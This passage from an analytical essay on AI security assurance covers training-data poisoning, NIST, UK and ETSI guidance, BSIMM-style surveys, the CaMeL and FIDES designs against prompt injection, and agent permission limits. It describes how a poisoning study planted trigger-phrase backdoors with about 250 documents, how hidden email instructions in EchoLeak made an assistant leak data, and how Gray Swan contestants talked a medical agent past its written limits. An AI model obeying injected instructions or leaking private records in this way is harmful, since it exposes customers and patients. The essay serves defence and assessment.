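3. AI security in 2026 is about where software security was in 1998. Specialists then talked mostly about buffer overflows and penetration tests, and now they talk mostly about prompt injection and red teaming. Software security moved on to code analysis, design review and BSIMM, and a similar move will "probably" work for AI.
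4. In the meantime, developers should clean up their "WHAT piles" and adopt good assurance processes. They still won't get a meter that reads off how secure an AI system is.

The first two points are mostly right, but they don't rule out testing. If published tests leak into training data, testers can write new ones and keep them secret. If security is a property of the whole system, testers can attack the whole system, as Gray Swan's contestants did with agents that had tools, records and rules.

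The comparison with 1998 describes the field's concerns well but is weaker as a forecast. BSIMM came later than penetration testing, but that doesn't make it better evidence, and nobody has shown that firms with fuller BSIMM scorecards make safer software. The clearest success against buffer overflows came from languages such as Rust that prevent them. This suggests that AI developers should look for a design that prevents prompt injection, which a survey of current practices won't find if no firm has built one.

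AI also differs from the software of 1998 in a way that supports McGraw's side. A programmer who found a buffer overflow could fix it for good. But Apostol Vassilev, who works on AI security at NIST, told a reporter that no finite set of guardrails holds up against every hostile prompt (Goldman, 2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*). He therefore wants companies to keep updating their guardrails, look for new attacks themselves, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. If a vendor must defend its system permanently, a buyer has good reason to ask how it does so. This seems a better argument for looking at practices than the historical one, though it doesn't show which practices work.

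### Cleaning the WHAT pile

A "WHAT pile" is training data. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa explain the term in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (2024). Programmers who know HOW to do a task write a program for it. Otherwise, they collect a huge number of examples of WHAT they want, such as pictures of tigers, and train a model on them.

Cleaning training data means removing what McGraw and colleagues call "poison, garbage, nonsense, and noise". They wrote that finishing this for a large general model was "perhaps ultimately undoable". Such models need trillions or tens of trillions of data points. If each were a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion. Developers therefore have to rely on automatic filters, which miss some of the bad data.

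How much filtering training data helps depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in 2025 by planting documents that trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough, both for a model with 600 million parameters and for one with 13 billion that had trained on more than 20 times as much data. If a filter catches 90% of planted documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 2,500. If it catches 99%, the attacker must plant 25,000. Filtering therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The experiment probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, while a criminal would have to get a developer to collect them.

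In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw explains that evidence about training data is scarce because building two large models from different data to compare them would cost more than $100 million. The poisoning study suggests that researchers could do this more cheaply by training many small models on data cleaned in different ways and attacking them all, although the results might not hold for the largest models.

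Even perfectly clean training data wouldn't protect the shop from prompt injection. The malicious email arrives after training, and the agent obeys it because it was trained to follow instructions. Cleaning helps with other risks, such as hidden triggers and private information that a model has memorized. If the shop trains a model on its old emails, it can first delete every customer's address so that the model can't memorize and reveal them. The shop has few enough emails for this to be practical.

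A company that buys a model can't clean the model's training data. McGraw would require developers to disclose what went into training, much as food companies list ingredients. He concedes that the list wouldn't explain how the model works, but he thinks buyers would at least know what they were buying.

### What the lists require

NIST has extended its list of recommended software practices, the SSDF, to AI models. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, add recommendations such as these:

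- Protect model weights, the numbers set during training, as carefully as source code.
- Check training data for signs of poisoning or tampering before using it, and track where it came from.
- Include hostile examples in the data for training and testing.
- Document the parts of the model that secure development practices don't cover.

Booth and colleagues write that developing AI is still more an art than an exact science, and that developers struggle to track everything that happens to a model in training. They call the profile a starting point, not a checklist. It doesn't cover the operation of finished systems, so even if a vendor followed every recommendation that applied to it, the shop would still have to decide who monitors the agent's refunds.

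If developers don't properly sanitize users' queries, attackers can use them for injection attacks. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query, which keeps data separate from commands in a database, so a vendor can attest only that it tried to sanitize queries, not that it succeeded.

NIST wrote the profile to satisfy an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but still listed it as final in 2026. The profile supplements version 1.1 of the SSDF. In December 2025 NIST released a draft of version 1.2, which adds practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates, and planned to finish it by March 31, 2026. In April the draft was still the latest news on NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework*.

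The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI then issued a technical specification with 13 core principles, 72 more detailed ones and five phases from design to end of life, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. In December 2025 the specification became a full European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (ETSI, 2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the UK code and to earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

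The UK code asks for more of what the shop needs, because it also covers running the system. It tells developers and operators to:

- give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems;
- keep a log of changes to system prompts, the owner's standing instructions to a model;
- treat a major update as a new version and test its security again;
- log what the system does and watch for unusual behaviour.

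The third item would help the hospital whose vendor keeps changing the model. The first item leaves a lot to the vendor's judgment, since a vendor might decide that its agent "needs" the whole customer table.

ETSI's standard appears to be voluntary. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it from December 31, 2025, and the EVS catalogue page, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation, so following it may not satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act.

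### What surveys record about AI

BSIMM's latest edition, BSIMM16, gives some idea of what firms do. Black Duck reports a 10% rise in teams that use attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities and a 12% rise in firms that rank risks to decide where they can safely use AI-written code. It also reports a 10% rise in firms that add custom rules to code review tools to catch faults typical of such code.

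Two of these three concern ordinary programs that an AI model helped to write. They are useful for the shop's order form, but they don't show whether anyone has secured its agent. The changes are also small. If 50 firms did something before, a 10% rise would mean five more. Some of the rise may also come from who took part, since the mix of participants changes between editions.

BSIMM16 did not change the model's list of activities, which Black Duck takes as a sign of maturity. But this leaves the scorecard without a line for practices such as limiting an agent's permissions. The previous edition added one activity, setting standards for adopting new technologies, with AI in mind. Black Duck's *BSIMM trends and recommendations* also names five existing activities that can help with AI security, such as creating attack patterns for specific technologies. A firm can score a 1 on that activity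 by studying attacks on its phone app, even if it hasn't studied attacks on its AI agent.

The security company UltraViolet Cyber has borrowed BSIMM's interview method and written a new list of activities for AI. For *Closing the Gap in Enterprise AI Security*, its staff interviewed leaders at ten organizations and scored each organization on 64 activities. They found the widest gaps between adoption and control in AI coding assistants and in agent identity, which concerns how other systems recognize an agent and decide what it may do.

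Its scoring is an improvement on a plain 1 or blank. As UltraViolet Cyber's *See Where Your AI Security Program Actually Stands* explains, an established activity counts as 1, an emerging one as 0.5 and an unobserved one as 0. The company's sample organization has 13 established activities and 36 emerging ones, so it scores

(13 × 1 + 36 × 0.5) / 64 ≈ 48%

An organization with 31 established activities and no others would get the same score, though its security might be very different. UltraViolet Cyber sells these assessments, and its public summary of the study gives no figures for attacks or losses.

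### Separating instructions from data

A parameterized query prevents SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's input. In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL that does something similar for AI agents. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, building on an earlier idea of Simon Willison's.

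CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan line by line. The first model sees only trusted instructions and turns them into a plan. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to answer questions about deliveries. The plan might look like this:

```
email = next_email()
code = extract(email, "order code")
order = look_up(code)
send(email.sender, order.status)
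```

The second model does the `extract` step. It reads the customer's email and returns an order code, but it has no tools, so it can't look anything up or send anything. If the email contains an instruction to send every customer's address to an attacker, the addresses aren't sent, because no line of the plan sends them. The model that wrote the plan never receives the email, so the attacker can't use the email to add such a line.

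An attacker could still trick the second model into returning someone else's order code, or type that code into the email. The plan would then send the attacker another customer's order status, much like the flaw with consecutive order numbers. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before the `send` step, the interpreter checks a rule the shop wrote, for example that order details may go only to the customer who placed the order. If the recipient isn't on the label, the interpreter stops without sending the email.

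CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help against its plan or its rules. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly relied on a model or detector to tell good text from bad, and a patient attacker could search for wording that fooled it. CaMeL's guarantee still assumes that the interpreter has no bugs, the shop's rules are right and the instructions really came from the owner.

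The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The difference is about seven tasks, too few for a precise estimate. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL, so the difference probably also depends a good deal on the choice of model and the engineering. CaMeL also typically needed nearly three times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, which makes each task more expensive.

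Several kinds of attack remain possible with CaMeL. If a hospital's agent summarizes a referral letter, hidden text in the letter can still make the summary wrong, because CaMeL controls actions and doesn't check whether text is true. Its rules may also require a person to approve doubtful actions, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. Attackers may learn secrets indirectly. If a plan fetches a web page once for each unpaid bill, whoever runs that page can count the bills. The seL4 proof had a similar gap because it didn't cover information leaked through timing.

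For the shop, CaMeL's biggest drawback may be reduced flexibility, because it works best when the first model can plan without reading the email. An agent that must "do whatever this customer asks" has to take its instructions from the email, which a stranger wrote.

Later designs are meant to restore some of that freedom. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Microsoft researchers called FIDES. It also labels data, but its planning model can change the plan as results come in. The system hides untrusted text from the planner, which can still send a separate model a narrow question about it, such as whether the customer wants a refund. An attacker may be able to change the answer from "no" to "yes", but can't put a new instruction in it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and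 colleagues, 2025) catalogues other designs with the same aim, which is to prevent untrusted text that an agent has read from triggering any action with serious consequences.

Like Rust, these designs have a clear mechanism, and a program enforces the rules no matter how busy the developers are. But Google tracked Android's memory errors for years across millions of lines of code in real use, while the figures for CaMeL come from 97 benchmark tasks. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for agents in real use.

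### Limiting what an agent can do

A simpler approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes take control of the agent and to limit its permissions accordingly. In the Gray Swan competition, only written instructions restricted the medical clerk agent to one patient's record, and contestants could persuade it to ignore them. If the software had let the agent open only that record, no prompt could have made it reveal another patient's record.

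Meta proposed a rule of thumb for this in 2025, which it called the "Agents Rule of Two". Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. The shop's agent has all three. The owner could reduce the danger in several ways:

| Limit | Worst result if an attacker controls the agent | Cost to the shop |
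|---|---|---|
| The agent can read all orders but can't issue refunds | It reveals every customer's address | Staff handle all refunds |
| The agent can read only the logged-in customer's orders | It reveals nothing about other customers | Customers have to log in |
| The agent can refund up to $50, 20 times a day | The shop loses $1,000 a day | Staff handle larger refunds and busy days |
| A person approves every reply and refund | A tired employee approves a bad one | Staff time on every email |

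The second and third limits can work together, and both hold even if every malicious email succeeds, so they are easier to judge than a low attack success rate. A model that resists 99.8% of attempts may still fail against someone who sends a thousand emails, but the refund limit keeps the loss to $1,000 a day.

An assessor can also check limits on an agent's access with ordinary software tests. For example, the assessor can use the agent's account to try to open another customer's order. The system should respond the same way every time, so the assessor doesn't need thousands of attempts to estimate how often it refuses. The code that enforces the limit may still have a bug, but developers know how to find and fix bugs of that kind.

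Permissions can't distinguish a legitimate refund from a false one when both are below the limit. A design like CaMeL can help by requiring that the amount come from the order record and not from the customer's email. Tight permissions, in turn, limit the damage if CaMeL's interpreter has a fault.

### The missing records

It would be harder to show that such practices reduce harm in real use. Researchers would need incident reports, consistently applied definitions, and records of which organizations adopted which practices and when.

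Some incident records already exist. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security had found and named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak internal data, without the victim clicking on anything. EchoLeak has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so the catalogue can record prompt injection. But an entry describes a vulnerability and usually omits what the agent was allowed to do and which protections were switched on. A useful incident report would include both, along with the model's version and how someone noticed the attack.

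Weaknesses in AI systems will also be awkward to count. Under the CVE rules, whether two faults count separately depends on whether developers could fix them independently. If ten products use the same easily manipulated model and nobody can fully fix it, each company will probably add its own filter or limit. The catalogue could then have ten entries for one weakness, or none if the companies regard it as a known limitation of AI.

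Common definitions are further along for general activities than for specific ones. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risk, matches its task *G.4.3 Gather attack trends* to the corresponding items in the SSDF, the SSDF's AI profile and BSIMM. Researchers could use such a table to combine records from firms that use different lists. But the task is vague. It involves monitoring new attacks on a firm's software and AI models, such as by following a threat feed or attending conferences, so a firm with a full-time research team and one that sends somebody to a conference could both report doing it. A statement such as "The agent's account can read only the current customer's records" would be a much better definition, because two assessors should agree on whether it is true.

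Researchers need the adoption dates to tell whether a protection was in place before an attack. BSIMM's assessors collect much of this information about ordinary software, but they keep it confidential, and UltraViolet Cyber publishes only pooled results.

Any study would also need the number of agents in use, including those that had no incident. And it would need a lot of them. Suppose 1% of agents suffer a known hijacking each year and a practice cuts that to 0.5%. By the same arithmetic as for the trial of software practices, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about

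8 × (0.01 + 0.005) / (0.01 − 0.005)² = 4,800

agents on each side, observed for a year. Ten organizations can't provide that, but a company that hosts agents for thousands of businesses might. It could switch on tighter permissions for randomly chosen customers first and for the rest a year later, and compare the two groups in the meantime. It would have to log attacks in the same way for both groups, because customers with tighter permissions might also get better monitoring and so report more of the attacks they suffer.
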